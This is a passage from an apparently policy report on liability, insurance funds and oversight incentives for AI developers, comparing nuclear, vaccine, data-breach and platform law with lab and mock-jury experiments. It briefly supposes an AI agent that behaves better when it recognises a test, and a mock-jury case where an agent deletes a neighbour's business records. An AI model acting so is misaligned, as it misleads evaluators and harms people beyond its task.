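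Trout proposes that governments require the major developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through a single mutual, an insurer that its policyholders own. The rule would exclude pure captives, insurers that a company sets up to cover only itself. A mutual could inspect every member and raise the premium of any that stopped monitoring, which would make the ten developers' agreement enforceable. He doubts that shared liability alone would have this effect, noting that American nuclear operators, who also share the cost of a large accident, formed an effective safety body only after Three Mile Island.

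The shortage of past accidents is a more serious obstacle. In the monitoring example, an unmonitored agent has a 10% chance of an accident each year, and an agent with both log review and the audit has a 3% chance. After ten years, about 35% of the developers that never monitored would have had no accidents, while about 26% of those that adopted both measures would have had at least one. A fund that relied on accident records would therefore undercharge many careless developers and overcharge many careful ones. The models would also have changed several times over those ten years.

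The fund would therefore have to measure risk in advance, as the tank insurers did. They knew which features to charge for. An engineering study of several hundred Californian sites, which Yin and colleagues cite, found that more than 75% of leaks came from tanks or pipes over 15 years old. Nobody has an equally reliable indicator for AI agents. Insurers can sometimes manage without claims data by modelling how losses happen, as they do for hurricanes and terrorism. Trout concludes from such cases that insurers can generally price known dangers but struggle with unidentified ones. Deliberate misuse is also harder to price, because criminals adapt to precautions.

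An insurer may also find it cheaper to reduce its customers' liability than the harm they cause. Trout gives examples from cyber insurance, where insurers have hired lawyers who help companies bury damaging information. He thinks strict liability would make this less worthwhile, though an insurer might still gain by discouraging research into what caused the harm.

Correlated accidents would threaten the fund's solvency. Suppose all ten developers leave their agents unmonitored and the fund holds $300 million, enough for three accidents. If accidents are independent, the fund will rarely run out, because four or more will happen in the same year only about 1.3% of the time. If the developers use such similar methods that one flaw would cause all ten accidents together, there is a 10% chance each year that the fund will owe $1 billion. Tanks at different petrol stations corrode separately,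 and Michigan's fund still fell about $235 million short of its expected costs. When a fund fails, either victims go unpaid or taxpayers cover the shortfall, and in both cases the developers avoid part of the cost.

### Harm that victims can't trace

Funds have the most to offer when victims don't know whose model harmed them. If phishing victims can trace only 20% of the harm in the monitoring example, a strictly liable developer pays for only that share and has no reason to monitor. Replacing lawsuits with a flat levy on ten developers would make this worse, because each would pay for only a tenth of the harm it caused. If the fund instead compensates only people who can't identify the model, and everyone else can still sue, the developer pays for the 20% that victims trace and a tenth of the remaining 80%, or 28% in total. That is just enough to make log review worthwhile, as long as the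 logs don't help more victims trace their losses.

If they do, experience rating becomes important. In the earlier example based on Arlen's work, monitoring raised the developer's costs from $20 million to $50 million. If a fund also charged the developer for its untraced harms, the developer would pay the full cost to society, which is $100 million without monitoring and $62 million with it. The developer would then gain nothing by avoiding evidence.

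To charge developers for harms that nobody can trace, the fund would need to estimate each developer's share. It could give every agent the same set of business tasks, count how often each one committed fraud, and multiply the result by how much customers used it. An agent that committed fraud half as often would cost its developer half as much for the same amount of use. The estimate would be too low for an agent that behaved better when it recognised a test. For models with published weights, the fund would also have to guess how many copies people were running, and for what.

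## Case histories from nuclear power, vaccines, data breaches and online platforms

Statistical studies can estimate how much an accident rate changed, but they seldom show who inspected what, or why. Case histories can show this, but not how much would have happened anyway. For example, American nuclear plants became much safer after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, but the accident alarmed regulators, investors and operators at the same time, and there was no unaffected nuclear industry in the 1980s to serve as a comparison.

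### Nuclear power

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits what the nuclear industry must pay the public after an accident. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), each plant site carries $500 million of private liability insurance. If the damage exceeds that, the owners of all 95 large commercial reactors share the excess equally, up to about $158 million per reactor. The two layers provide $15.5 billion, or about $16.3 billion with a 5% surcharge. Above that, the industry owes nothing, and Congress decides whether anyone pays. In return, reactor owners accept all liability to the public, and after a severe release they give up most of their legal defences.

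An operator that causes an accident pays the same charge per reactor as every other operator. The owner of a single reactor would bear about 1% of the second layer, however careless it had been, so the charge gives it as little incentive to run its own plant safely as any flat levy would. But the charge does give each operator a stake in how the others run their plants. Devanney, a commentator on nuclear power, writes that after Three Mile Island the operators realised they insured one another, in what he calls a "suicide pact", and set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect every plant.

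The timing fits, since the industry founded INPO nine months after the Three Mile Island accident, but the pact still exposed operators to only small charges. Congress had added the shared charge in 1975, capped it at $5 million per reactor, and didn't raise the cap to $63 million until 1988. Claims from the accident came to about $71 million, which the first layer of insurance covered, so the other operators paid nothing.

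Utilities had bigger worries than the shared-liability charge. INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) attributes the industry's commitment to its recognition that any one utility's actions affect them all. The presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, which studied INPO as a model for offshore drilling, similarly called INPO a product of self-interest, because an industry's reputation and perhaps its survival depend on its worst performers (quoted in World Nuclear News, *Nuclear power a leader in safety*). Shared liability probably reinforced utilities' fear of one another's failures, but they would have had that fear without it.

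*Changing Business as Usual* (2011), a chapter of the commission's report, describes INPO's inspections. INPO visited each site every two years with a team of about twenty people. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest worked at other utilities and joined for that one inspection. The team spent two weeks analysing the plant's data and two weeks on site, and INPO then graded the plant from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year, INPO's president met privately with the chief executives of all 26 utilities and told them every plant's grade. An executive whose plant had earned a 4 had to explain why at the meeting. A 5 meant a shutdown, though no plant had received one since the late 1980s.

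INPO can also suspend a member that won't improve. As of 2007 it had never done so, but it expected that a suspended utility would struggle to get insurance. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual that the operators own, checks INPO's reports for problems that might affect whether it can insure a plant. It covers damage to the operators' own plants and their lost output, not their liability to the public. Cleaning up the wrecked reactor at Three Mile Island cost about $1 billion, many times the cost of the public's claims. Much of the discipline therefore comes from the operators' risk of losing an expensive reactor, and a developer faces no comparable loss when its agent defrauds strangers.

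In the early 1980s, a typical plant produced 63% of its potential output and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007, INPO reports, the median plant produced more than 91%, most plants had no automatic shutdowns, and workers' radiation doses and accident rates had fallen by a factor of seven. Over the same period, federal regulators had tightened their rules and operators had gained decades of experience. INPO's Jeff Place gives the utilities' own teams most of the credit for these improvements in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026).

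Running reactors better was also profitable. At a hypothetical price of $40 per megawatt-hour, a 1,000-megawatt reactor earns almost $100 million more a year if its output rises from 63% to 91% of capacity. INPO's 2007 budget was $81.6 million, or less than $800,000 for each of the country's 104 reactors. Reviewing an AI agent's logs might likewise make the agent more reliable and easier to sell, but nobody has shown that it is nearly as profitable.

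### Whether the cap is a subsidy

Critics of the Price-Anderson Act object that operators don't pay the full cost of the worst accidents, and that this makes nuclear power look cheaper than it is. Supporters reply that the act gives victims a secure source of money, probably sooner than lawsuits would, at little cost to taxpayers. The industry still considers the act's liability limits necessary for building reactors in the United States.

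The 2011 Fukushima accident offers evidence against capping liability, but also against relying on unlimited liability. The Congressional Research Service notes that three reactors released radiation and that damage to the public has exceeded $90 billion. For a similar accident at one American site, the industry's liability would stop at $47.8 billion, leaving nearly half of the harm uncovered. *Catastrophic Liability* points out that a cap on liability doesn't limit the risk itself. Japanese law, by contrast, made the operator liable without fault and without limit, but the operator couldn't pay, so the government had to step in. The prospect of unlimited liability hadn't produced good oversight either. *Catastrophic Liability* cites research by Juraku and Sugawara, who found that nuclear governance in Japan had encouraged the "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge.

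Removing the liability cap would do less for oversight than its critics might hope, because an operator's assets also limit what it can pay. American operators share a second layer of liability that is far larger than most of them could pay alone, but reactors below 100 megawatts don't contribute to it. The owner of a plant made up only of such reactors therefore has no financial stake in how other operators behave.

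### Shared liability for AI developers

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025, in Lawfare) proposes a similar arrangement for the companies that build the most advanced models. If one of them caused a catastrophe and couldn't pay for all of it, the others would have to cover the rest. Friedman takes the design from state guaranty funds, in which solvent insurers pay the claims of an insolvent one. Unlike reactor owners, the developers would pay unequal shares, based on how risky each company was. A formula might estimate that risk from a company's computing power, the number of parameters in its models and its revenue from AI.

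Suppose that five developers have $50 billion each, and that one of them has a 1% chance each year of causing $200 billion of harm. If it alone is liable, it expects to lose $500 million a year, and victims expect to bear the other $1.5 billion. If liability is shared and its four rivals split the remaining harm equally, each rival expects to lose $375 million a year. A safeguard that costs $600 million and halves the risk would save the risky developer only $250 million, so it wouldn't buy the safeguard by itself. But the safeguard would also save each rival $187.5 million, so all five companies would come out ahead if each rival contributed $100 million.

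None of the rivals would pay the $400 million alone, so the scheme works only if they can agree. Friedman expects them to negotiate common safety practices and outside audits, and to share tools for detecting and constraining dangerous behaviour, from which no single company can profit much. The law could exempt such agreements from antitrust rules. The companies might also form a mutual insurer that gives better cover to members that take more precautions.

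The obvious objection is moral hazard, since a developer might take more risks if its rivals will pay for part of the damage. Friedman answers that the rivals would owe nothing until the responsible company had exhausted its own ability to pay. In the example, the risky developer still loses its full $50 billion, as it would under ordinary liability, and the rivals cover a loss that victims would otherwise bear. If the rivals think the scheme has made a competitor reckless, they have more reason to watch that competitor. Friedman concedes that bankrupting the company could be a mistake if it were the one best placed to prevent further harm, and considers lower thresholds for the rivals' payments, perhaps with the payments made as loans that the company must repay.

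The formula is a more serious weakness, because computing power, parameter count and revenue measure a company's size better than its care. A developer that doubled its log review would still owe the same share, so the pressure to improve oversight would have to come from its rivals. Friedman also acknowledges that the scheme has little effect if courts rarely hold developers liable, which is a real possibility for purely financial losses and for harms that victims can't trace.

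AI developers would find it harder to arrange inspections of one another than reactor operators did. Most American utilities in 1979 sold power to customers who had no other supplier, so an engineer from another utility posed no commercial threat. AI developers compete over the things an inspector would need to see, and some might welcome a rival's collapse if they had to pay only a small enough share of the damages. A pool of five developers also offers less protection than a pool of 95 reactors, especially if one flaw affects all five.

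### Vaccines

Price-Anderson capped liability for nuclear accidents but left claims in the courts, whereas Congress replaced most lawsuits over childhood vaccines with a compensation program. In the early 1980s parents began suing over the combined vaccine for diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, which they blamed for seizures and brain damage. Later research cast doubt on many of these claims, but the suits were expensive whether or not they succeeded. Manufacturers faced nine suits between 1978 and 1981, and more than 200 a year by the middle of the decade. Two of the three American manufacturers left the market. The third, Lederle, estimated its potential liability at 200 times its annual sales of the vaccine.

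The National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986 set up a no-fault compensation fund. A family files its claim against the government, not the manufacturer, and a specialist official of a federal court decides it. If the injury appears on an official table and began within the listed time after vaccination, the family doesn't have to prove that the vaccine caused it. Families must file a claim with the fund before they can sue a manufacturer.

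A tax on each dose pays for the awards. At first the rates roughly reflected the injuries Congress expected from each vaccine, ranging from a few cents for some to more than $4 for the one at the centre of the lawsuits. In 1997 Congress replaced them with a flat 75 cents for each disease that a dose prevents. Neither version depended on a manufacturer's safety record, so a company could not lower its tax by making its vaccine safer than a competitor's.

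The government took over much of the work of monitoring vaccine injuries. The Act required doctors and manufacturers to report certain problems after vaccination, and in 1990 two federal health agencies began to collect these reports in the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System. Anyone can submit a report, so the system is good for detecting unusual problems but poor for establishing their cause. The Vaccine Safety Datalink, which began the same year, gives researchers access to the medical records of large health care organisations, so they can check whether an illness is more common after vaccination. Manufacturers still had to test their vaccines before sale and report problems afterwards, but they were no longer the main source of information about injuries.

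The withdrawal of RotaShield, a vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in infants, shows the system at its best. The government licensed the vaccine in August 1998. By the following July, the reporting system had received 15 reports of a dangerous bowel obstruction in vaccinated infants, and officials recommended that doctors stop using it. The manufacturer withdrew it in October 1999 without a lawsuit forcing it to, and lost a product it had spent years developing. Vaccine makers still have a strong commercial reason to avoid dangerous designs, because a single official recommendation can end their sales.

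*Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011) concerned the limits of the manufacturers' protection. Hannah Bruesewitz received Lederle's vaccine in 1992, at six months old, and began having seizures within a day. Officials removed her condition from the table a month before her parents filed their claim, so her parents had to prove that the vaccine had caused it, and they failed. They then sued the manufacturer, arguing that it should have adopted a safer design. The Act bars such suits if the injury came from side effects that were "unavoidable" even though the vaccine was properly made and carried proper warnings.

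The Supreme Court ruled six to two for the manufacturer. Justice Scalia reasoned that the Act lists production and warnings as things a manufacturer must get right, but not design. He argued that a lawyer can nearly always imagine a different vaccine that would not have harmed a particular child, so if that were enough for a lawsuit, almost no side effect would count as unavoidable. He also read the Act as a bargain in which manufacturers pay for the fund in exchange for avoiding unpredictable juries, while federal agencies oversee design.

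Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ginsburg, would have protected a manufacturer only if it showed that no safer design was feasible. She argued that the government licenses a vaccine if it is safe and effective, without asking whether the company could have made a better one. Many vaccines have only one or two makers, so competition does little to improve them. In her view, the decision left a "regulatory vacuum" in which nobody ensured that designs kept up with science.

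Later events could support either side of the dispute. American doctors switched to a purified whooping cough vaccine with fewer side effects during the 1990s, after the Act had taken effect. But companies had begun work on it while they still faced the lawsuits of the 1980s, and the government later recommended it.

For AI, the history suggests that a fund could replace lawsuits without ending oversight if a public agency monitored the products and could stop their sale. The agency would have a harder job than the vaccine officials, who studied a stable product and could count the doses. A developer may change its model every few months, and a phishing victim has no equivalent of a medical record to show which model was used.

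### Data breaches

INPO's inspectors can write frankly because members keep the reports private and avoid using them in litigation. Companies that investigate a data breach usually have no such arrangement. In 2002 California passed the first American law requiring companies to report breaches of personal information, and customers who learned of a theft could then sue. Companies began to put lawyers in charge of their investigations, because American law often protects a consultant's work from disclosure if it was prepared to help a lawyer give advice or in expectation of a lawsuit.

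Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods held 69 interviews with lawyers, investigators, insurers, regulators and others between 2020 and 2022 for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023). All 23 lawyers said they did not always encourage a final written report on how a breach had happened, and about half said they normally told investigators not to write one. One investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases.

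Many of the lawyers blamed recent court decisions. In 2020 a federal court made Capital One hand over an investigator's report on a large breach, even though the bank's law firm had supervised the work. One lawyer said about three-quarters of his cases had produced written reports before that ruling, and at most a quarter did afterwards. Another said that when plaintiffs demand the report, it is easier to tell them there isn't one.

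The lawyers also shaped the investigations. Some told investigators to leave out recommendations, because a company that adopted only some of them would look careless if one of the others would have stopped the next attack. Some preferred investigators who had never worked for the company, because courts were more likely to keep their findings confidential, even though newcomers had to learn the network during an emergency. Reports were more likely when the company had good security to show, so the worst failures, from which there was most to learn, were the least documented.

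Lawyers often replied that they could pass on advice by word of mouth. Investigators compared this to a game of telephone, and one pointed out that nobody can read 7,000 internet addresses aloud to a client who needs to block them. Technical staff also have a weaker case for a bigger budget if no outside expert has put the recommendation in writing. Insurers learn less because lawyers often refuse to share documents with them.

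Schwarcz and colleagues acknowledge that interviews can't establish how common a practice is or what causes it. They also didn't measure whether companies without reports suffered more breaches later. Investigators are paid to write reports and specialist lawyers are paid to keep information confidential, so each group had a financial interest in its own account. But the lawyers described conduct that makes them look bad, and they gave the same motive that the theory of strategic ignorance predicts.

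The interview findings were more encouraging about tests that companies run before any breach. Lawyers toned down alarming language and sometimes kept a bad assessment in draft, but most interviewees thought fear of lawsuits rarely stopped companies from testing, because the benefit of preventing an attack far outweighed the legal risk. This applies only partly to AI, because a hacked company is itself a victim and gains directly from preventing the attack, while a developer whose agent could harm strangers gains from preventing that harm mainly by avoiding liability and bad publicity.

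Schwarcz and colleagues propose protecting an investigation's materials whether or not a lawyer was involved, and requiring companies to disclose specific evidence and analysis about the attack.

### What cyber insurance suggests about AI

Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) argue in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* that heavier liability would lead AI companies to buy insurance, but that insurers wouldn't reward them for being careful. American officials had hoped for such rewards in cybersecurity. In 2012 the Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to discuss how to expand cyber insurance, believing that insurers would find out which precautions worked and offer discounts for them.

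The market grew, but insurers mostly didn't offer the discounts. They lacked data because companies hid attacks, and attackers changed their methods. After an unexpected surge of ransomware in 2019 and 2020, insurers doubled or tripled many premiums. They judged customers by questionnaires, which might record that a company used a second login check but not that it had forgotten to switch the check on for old accounts. Most insurers ended up setting prices by revenue and industry. Schwarcz and Wolff add in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025) that brokers and clients also resisted intrusive inspections, and that an insurer that insisted on them risked losing business to one that didn't.

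Schwarcz and Wolff expect the same with AI, only worse, because experts agree even less about which safeguards work. They want governments to require incident reports, tests and audits early. Congress didn't pass a general law requiring reports of attacks on critical infrastructure until 2022, twenty years after California's breach law. Schwarcz and Wolff make an exception for risks such as self-driving car crashes, which are visible and frequent enough for insurers to study.

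The argument is strongest for the thousands of businesses that deploy AI, which resemble the customers of cyber insurers. It is weaker for the few companies that build frontier models, because an insurer could monitor them as closely as the nuclear mutual monitors its members with the help of INPO's reports. A very large developer may also bear much of its own risk, in which case liability affects it directly and the insurer's crude pricing matters less.

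### Online platforms

In the early days of online services, a company could increase its liability by looking at what its users wrote. CompuServe carried Rumorville, an electronic newsletter about journalism that an outside firm uploaded without any review by CompuServe. When a competitor sued over allegedly defamatory statements in it, a federal court in New York compared CompuServe to a bookshop or library. The court held in *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991) that such a distributor is liable only if it knew or had reason to know of the defamation, and that CompuServe did not.

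To keep its service family-friendly, Prodigy published rules for its message boards, used software to block offensive words and appointed board leaders who could delete messages. In October 1994 an anonymous user of its Money Talk board accused the brokerage Stratton Oakmont of fraud. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), the court treated Prodigy as a publisher, like a newspaper, because it had chosen to control what appeared. A publisher can be liable for a defamatory statement it didn't know about. Prodigy received about 60,000 messages a day, too many to check them all, and would have faced less legal risk if it had checked none.

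Congress responded within a year with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act (1996), which bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else supplied. It also protects a service that removes objectionable material in good faith. The official explanation of the bill named the Prodigy decision as one that Congress meant to overturn.

Section 230 removed the penalty for moderation but did not require services to moderate. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court read the law more broadly than the Prodigy problem required, holding that it protected America Online even after the company had been told about the posts at issue. Someone had advertised T-shirts joking about the Oklahoma City bombing and listed Kenneth Zeran's telephone number in the posts. At the worst point he received a threatening call about every two minutes,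 and he complained that America Online was slow to remove the posts. The court feared that if complaints could make a service liable, it would delete whatever people complained about and avoid looking for problems, since finding them might count as notice.

That fear was reasonable, but the ruling meant that a service that ignored a complaint owed the victim no more than one that acted on it. Arlen and Kraakman's composite rule would have protected a firm that monitored but still made it pay for the remaining harm, whereas Section 230 gave firms the protection without making them pay. Large platforms later employed many thousands of moderators, but advertisers and users who disliked abuse gave them enough reason to do so, and nobody can say how much moderation a different rule would have produced.

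Copyright offers a partial comparison, because Section 230 doesn't cover it. Under a 1998 law, a service that hosts its users' files can avoid damages for their infringements only if it meets several conditions, including removing material promptly once a copyright owner notifies it. Services therefore built systems to handle these notices. The law expressly imposes no general duty on them to search for infringement. It has the weakness the *Zeran* court predicted, because a false notice can also lead a service to remove lawful material.

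AI developers probably can't rely on Section 230 for what their models write. It protects a service only for information that someone else provided, whereas a model composes its own answers. Christopher Cox and Ron Wyden, who co-wrote the law, have both said that it doesn't cover those answers. Courts would then have to decide, without guidance from Section 230, whether a developer that reads its logs and misses a problem owes more in damages than a developer that never reads them.

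## Laboratory experiments and mock juries

In a laboratory, researchers can compare how much similar people spend on care under different liability rules. Accident data rarely isolate the effect of a liability rule because changes in wealth and technology also affect accident rates, as Geistfeld notes in *Tort Law in the Laboratory* (2016).

### Students playing firms

In *An Experimental Study of Single-Actor Accidents* (1990), Kornhauser and Schotter had participants choose among many levels of care over 35 rounds. The standard model predicts the same care under negligence and strict liability. When the negligence standard was set at the socially best level, participants kept to it steadily. Under strict liability, they spent too much on care at first and too little towards the end. This may be because people can see from a negligence standard how much to spend, but have to work it out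 under strict liability. A negligence standard would give AI developers less guidance, because courts haven't yet said how much oversight counts as due care.

Accidents in that experiment cost only the person who caused them. Angelova, Armantier and colleagues (2013), in *Relative Performance of Liability Rules*, added a real victim. They recruited 192 students at the University of Jena, and 180 of them earned a place in the main experiment by adding up numbers. Each started with 40 units of experimental money, worth about €6.70, and faced a 5% chance of an accident in each of five rounds. Paying one unit reduced the chance to 1% for that round. An accident wiped out another student's money, which was 30 units in half the sessions and 50 in the others. A liable student could therefore repay a loss of 30 units in full, but not a loss of 50.

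Under strict liability, paying for safety saved a student at least 1.2 units on average (4% of 30). Under negligence, it saved at least 1.5 units, because a student who had paid owed nothing. The model therefore predicts that students would always pay under either rule and never pay without liability. Students actually paid 50% of the time without liability, 66% under strict liability and 70% under negligence. The difference between the two liability rules could be due to chance.

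Liability increased care, but much less than predicted, partly because many students protected strangers even without it. The increase came mainly from students who described themselves as selfish. A company under pressure from investors may behave more like these students than like the average student, so the averages may understate how much liability affects it.

Students who couldn't fully compensate the victim took about as much care as those who could. Under strict liability, they paid for safety 64% of the time, compared with 68% for the others. Under negligence, the figures were 72% and 69%. This is weak evidence against the judgment-proof problem, because all the students still had a lot to lose. In the model, a strictly liable student stops paying for safety only when her assets fall below 25 units, and nobody had less than 35. In the monitoring example, log review has the same cost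 and effect as the students' safety measure, with each unit equal to $1 million, so its threshold is $25 million. A developer that limited its risk to $5 million by making its AI system the defendant would be far below that.

### Two firms and one accident

Insolvency had a large effect in *Efficiency of sharing liability rules* (Garcia, Jacob and Lambert, 2021), which gave participants less to lose. In the experiment, 240 students in Strasbourg played pairs of firms that polluted the same area for 20 rounds. If the firms invested x and y in safety, the harm was 500e^(−0.1(x + y)), so it fell from 500 towards zero as they invested more. Under separate liability, each firm owed half the harm. Under joint and several liability, it also had to cover whatever its partner couldn't pay. Society would have been best off if each firm had invested about 13. The table gives the richer firm's figure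 first.

| Assets | Rule | Predicted investment | Average investment | Average harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 and 55 | Joint and several | 10.7 and 10.7 | 13.1 and 9.0 | 62 |
| 120 and 55 | Separate | 10.7 and 10.7 | 12.6 and 7.8 | 78 |
| 120 and 20 | Joint and several | 19.6 and 0 | 15.9 and 3.1 | 104 |
| 120 and 20 | Separate | 16.1 and 0 | 15.5 and 0.9 | 108 |
| 80 and 20 | Joint and several | 0 and 0 | 2.1 and 0.6 | 423 |
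| 80 and 20 | Separate | 0 and 0 | 3.4 and 1.4 | 394 |

When neither firm could pay its share, care almost disappeared. Many participants invested at first, but by the last round nearly everyone had stopped.

Joint and several liability is supposed to make a rich firm do more to reduce harm when its partner is poor, as a developer might if its deployer had no money. In an experiment by Garcia and colleagues, students playing the rich firm invested about the same under this rule as under separate liability. The researchers conclude that joint and several liability was better for society when both firms could pay, and that separate liability was better when at least one couldn't. But the two firms in the experiment could reduce the harm equally well, whereas a deployer may be unable to audit the developer's model.

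### Who receives the money

In economic models, a firm doesn't care whether it pays a victim or someone else. *Fines versus Damages* (Baumann, Friehe and Langenbach, 2020) tested this with 308 participants in Bonn. Half of them could spend up to 240 points to lower the chance of an accident from 100% to as low as 20%. If an accident happened, another participant lost 300 points, and the person responsible lost 270, either to the victim as damages or to a charity as a fine. Participants spent about 25% more on care when the money went to the victim. A levy that a developer pays into a compensation fund might likewise encourage less care than equal damages paid to victims, although who receives the money may not affect an executive approving a budget.

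Liability may also change what people consider acceptable. In *Laws and Norms*, Deffains, Espinosa and Fluet compared strict liability, negligence and no liability. They found that liability made participants more considerate of strangers even when enforcement was too weak to make harmful choices unprofitable. The effect seemed stronger under strict liability.

Arlen and Talley (2008), in *Experimental Law and Economics*, argue that the validity of an experiment depends on its purpose and on the theory of behaviour behind it. These experiments are reasonable tests of whether people respond to liability at all, but poor guides to how much a developer would spend on interpretability. The students in Jena earned €8.65 on average, and none of them had shareholders, an insurer or evidence to hide. The software also recorded exactly who had paid for safety, so the negligence rule was applied without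 error, whereas a court judging the quality of a developer's log review would have much less information.

### How percentages of fault become payments

When several parties contribute to an injury, an American jury often assigns each of them a percentage of the fault. Under comparative fault, also called comparative negligence, the victim's own percentage reduces the damages. Suppose a victim loses $100,000, and the jury assigns 10% of the fault to the victim, 20% to a developer and 70% to a user who has no money. If each defendant owes only its own share, the victim collects $20,000. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect $90,000 from the developer.

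Some states add thresholds. For example, a defendant may face joint and several liability only if it is at least 51% at fault, and a victim who is half at fault may recover nothing. Contributory negligence, the harshest rule for victims, denies compensation to anyone even 1% at fault.

### When jurors blame the AI system

An AI system can't be a defendant under current law, so any fault that jurors would like to assign to it has to go elsewhere. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, studied where it goes. They recruited 199 Americans with at least a bachelor's degree through Prolific, an online research service, and gave each of them two of four written cases. Every case involved a loss of $100,000:

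- A fan posts fake recordings of an influencer's voice, one of them made with AI, and a scammer uses one to convince her husband that she has been kidnapped.
- A man passes on an AI system's diet plan to a friend and adds his own advice to fast, which damages the friend's kidneys.
- An editor uploads an author's unpublished novel to an AI system, which later reproduces long excerpts for other users.
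- A restaurant owner asks an AI agent to fix his slow website, and it deletes a neighbour's business records from their shared server.

The participants first divided fault among the victim, the user, the AI system and the company that, in every case, had both developed and deployed it. Of the 190 who passed the attention checks for both cases, 36% assigned some fault to the AI system at least once. Participants did so in nearly 40% of answers about the novel and 37% of those about the deleted records, but only 16% of those about the kidnapping and 10% of those about the diet. One participant gave the agent 65% of the fault for deleting the records and the company none, because the company "wasn't directly involved in the deletion". Another gave the agent 35%, but noted that it could delete files only if the company's settings allowed it to. People who thought of AI systems as having minds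 were at most slightly more likely to blame them.

Nguyen and colleagues then told participants that an AI system can't legally be at fault, and asked them to divide the fault again. In the case of the novel, three participants had each originally assigned 10% of the fault to the author, 40% to the company, 35% to the editor and 15% to the AI system. The table shows the different ways they reassigned the AI system's 15%, and what the company would owe under each.

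| How the participant reassigned the AI system's 15% | Author | Company | Editor | Company owes only its own share | Company owes under joint and several liability if the editor can't pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All to the company | 10% | 55% | 35% | $55,000 | $90,000 |
| In proportion to existing shares | 12% | 47% | 41% | $47,000 | $88,000 |
| More to the author and editor, less to the company | 25% | 30% | 45% | $30,000 | $75,000 |

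Of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI system, 71 ended up assigning noticeably more fault to the victim, the user or both. Often this was only because participants scaled up everyone's share. In 26 answers, however, the victim or user received more fault than proportional scaling would explain. These were only about 7% of all answers in the study, but they are the most worrying for oversight.

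In the monitoring example, suppose that courts count the audit as due care and that a careless developer pays only its own share of the harm. The developer will commission the audit if it expects that share to be more than a third. It would therefore commission the audit if juries gave it 55% or 47% of the fault, but at 30% it would only review the logs. The user and victim would then bear more of the loss and have more reason to be careful, but neither can inspect the model. Madeleine Clare Elish's term "moral crumple zone" describes a similar tendency to blame the nearest human operator for a machine's failure.

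Vicarious liability would prevent this by adding the AI system's whole share to the company's. In *Spencer v. Johnson* (2021), a Pennsylvania jury assigned 19% of the fault to an employee and 45% to the employer. The court added the two, which put the employer's share at 64%, above the state's 60% threshold for joint and several liability. Under entity liability, the AI system would keep its share, and the developer would lose at most the capital it had put in.

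The study can't show how jurors would divide fault between a developer and a separate deployer. Nguyen and colleagues expect such companies to settle that by contract, which may leave the deployer paying for flaws it can't find. They also cite an experiment by Lima and others in which people expected developers to pay more than users for harm caused by machines. People may therefore answer differently when asked who should pay than when asked who was at fault.

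### Whether jurors adjust percentages to change who pays

In the final stage, Nguyen and colleagues taught participants how fault determines payment and showed them a calculator that updated as they entered percentages of fault. Two-thirds of participants learned a rule with a threshold. Those who wanted to help the victim could raise the company's share of fault from 50% to 51%, or lower the victim's from 50% to 49%.

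Participants who had learned a threshold rule crossed the threshold in only 10 of 258 answers, nine times in the victim's favour. Participants who hadn't been told about the thresholds crossed them in 3 of 131. No single rule had a statistically clear effect, but across all the rules combined, outcomes favourable to the victim were about four percentage points more common. None of the participants who crossed a threshold mentioned money. One raised the company's fault from 10% to exactly 51% after assuming, without any support in the case, that the company might have told the editor his upload would be safe.

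The study may underestimate such adjustments. Participants saw their earlier answers before giving new ones, which probably encouraged consistency. For contributory negligence, only 23% of the answers started close enough to the threshold to test the idea well. In real trials, Best and Donohue found that juries were less likely to assign victims more than 50% of the fault in states where doing so would deny them all compensation. That comparison is observational, so other differences between the states may explain the result.

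Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for companies and users that deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care. Their proposal would restore much of the developer's incentive when jurors shift blame to a user who can't pay, but it wouldn't help in the 23 answers in which only the victim's share rose. Colorado's 2026 law instead divides fault between developers and deployers in some discrimination cases.

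### How jurors judge companies

Jurors generally expect more of a company than of a person. Diamond and Salerno's *Empirical analysis of juries in tort cases* describes an experiment by MacCoun in which the defendant was a poor individual, a rich individual or a corporation. Awards were higher against the corporation than against an equally rich individual, but the defendant's wealth made no difference to liability or ordinary damages. Diamond and Salerno attribute the higher standard to jurors' belief that companies know more and can better avoid harm. A jury may therefore be unsympathetic to a developer that pleads ignorance after choosing not to test its model.

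Testing could also count against a developer in court, because an ambiguous result may look like a clear warning after someone has been hurt. People who know that an accident happened tend to think it was easier to foresee than it was, and experiments have found this hindsight bias in judges as well as jurors. Studies have found mixed results on whether jurors award higher compensatory damages when a defendant's conduct was especially bad. One possible explanation is that jurors do this when they cannot award punitive damages. If so, evidence that a developer knew of a risk could increase what it pays even where punitive damages are unavailable.

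However, jurors are not especially generous to victims. Plaintiffs won 51% of the tort cases that American state juries decided in 2005. In a study of 1,452 malpractice claims, 73% of outcomes matched independent experts' view of whether there had been a medical error. In most of the other claims, a victim of an error went uncompensated. If AI cases turned out similarly, careless developers would escape liability more often than careful ones would pay.

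A mock juror who reads one paragraph at home hears no lawyers or witnesses and doesn't have to persuade anyone else. Some comparisons have found similar verdicts in simple and realistic simulations, but Diamond and Salerno warn that leaving out important parts of a trial can be misleading. When researchers recorded 50 real civil juries in Arizona, jurors corrected or answered about half of one another's mistakes and questions about the law. Deliberation might therefore stop a juror from holding the victim responsible for the AI system's behaviour, especially if the victim's lawyer had explained who trained it. But the company's lawyer could also argue that the user should have watched the system more closely.

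## What AI developers and insurers have done under the threat of lawsuits

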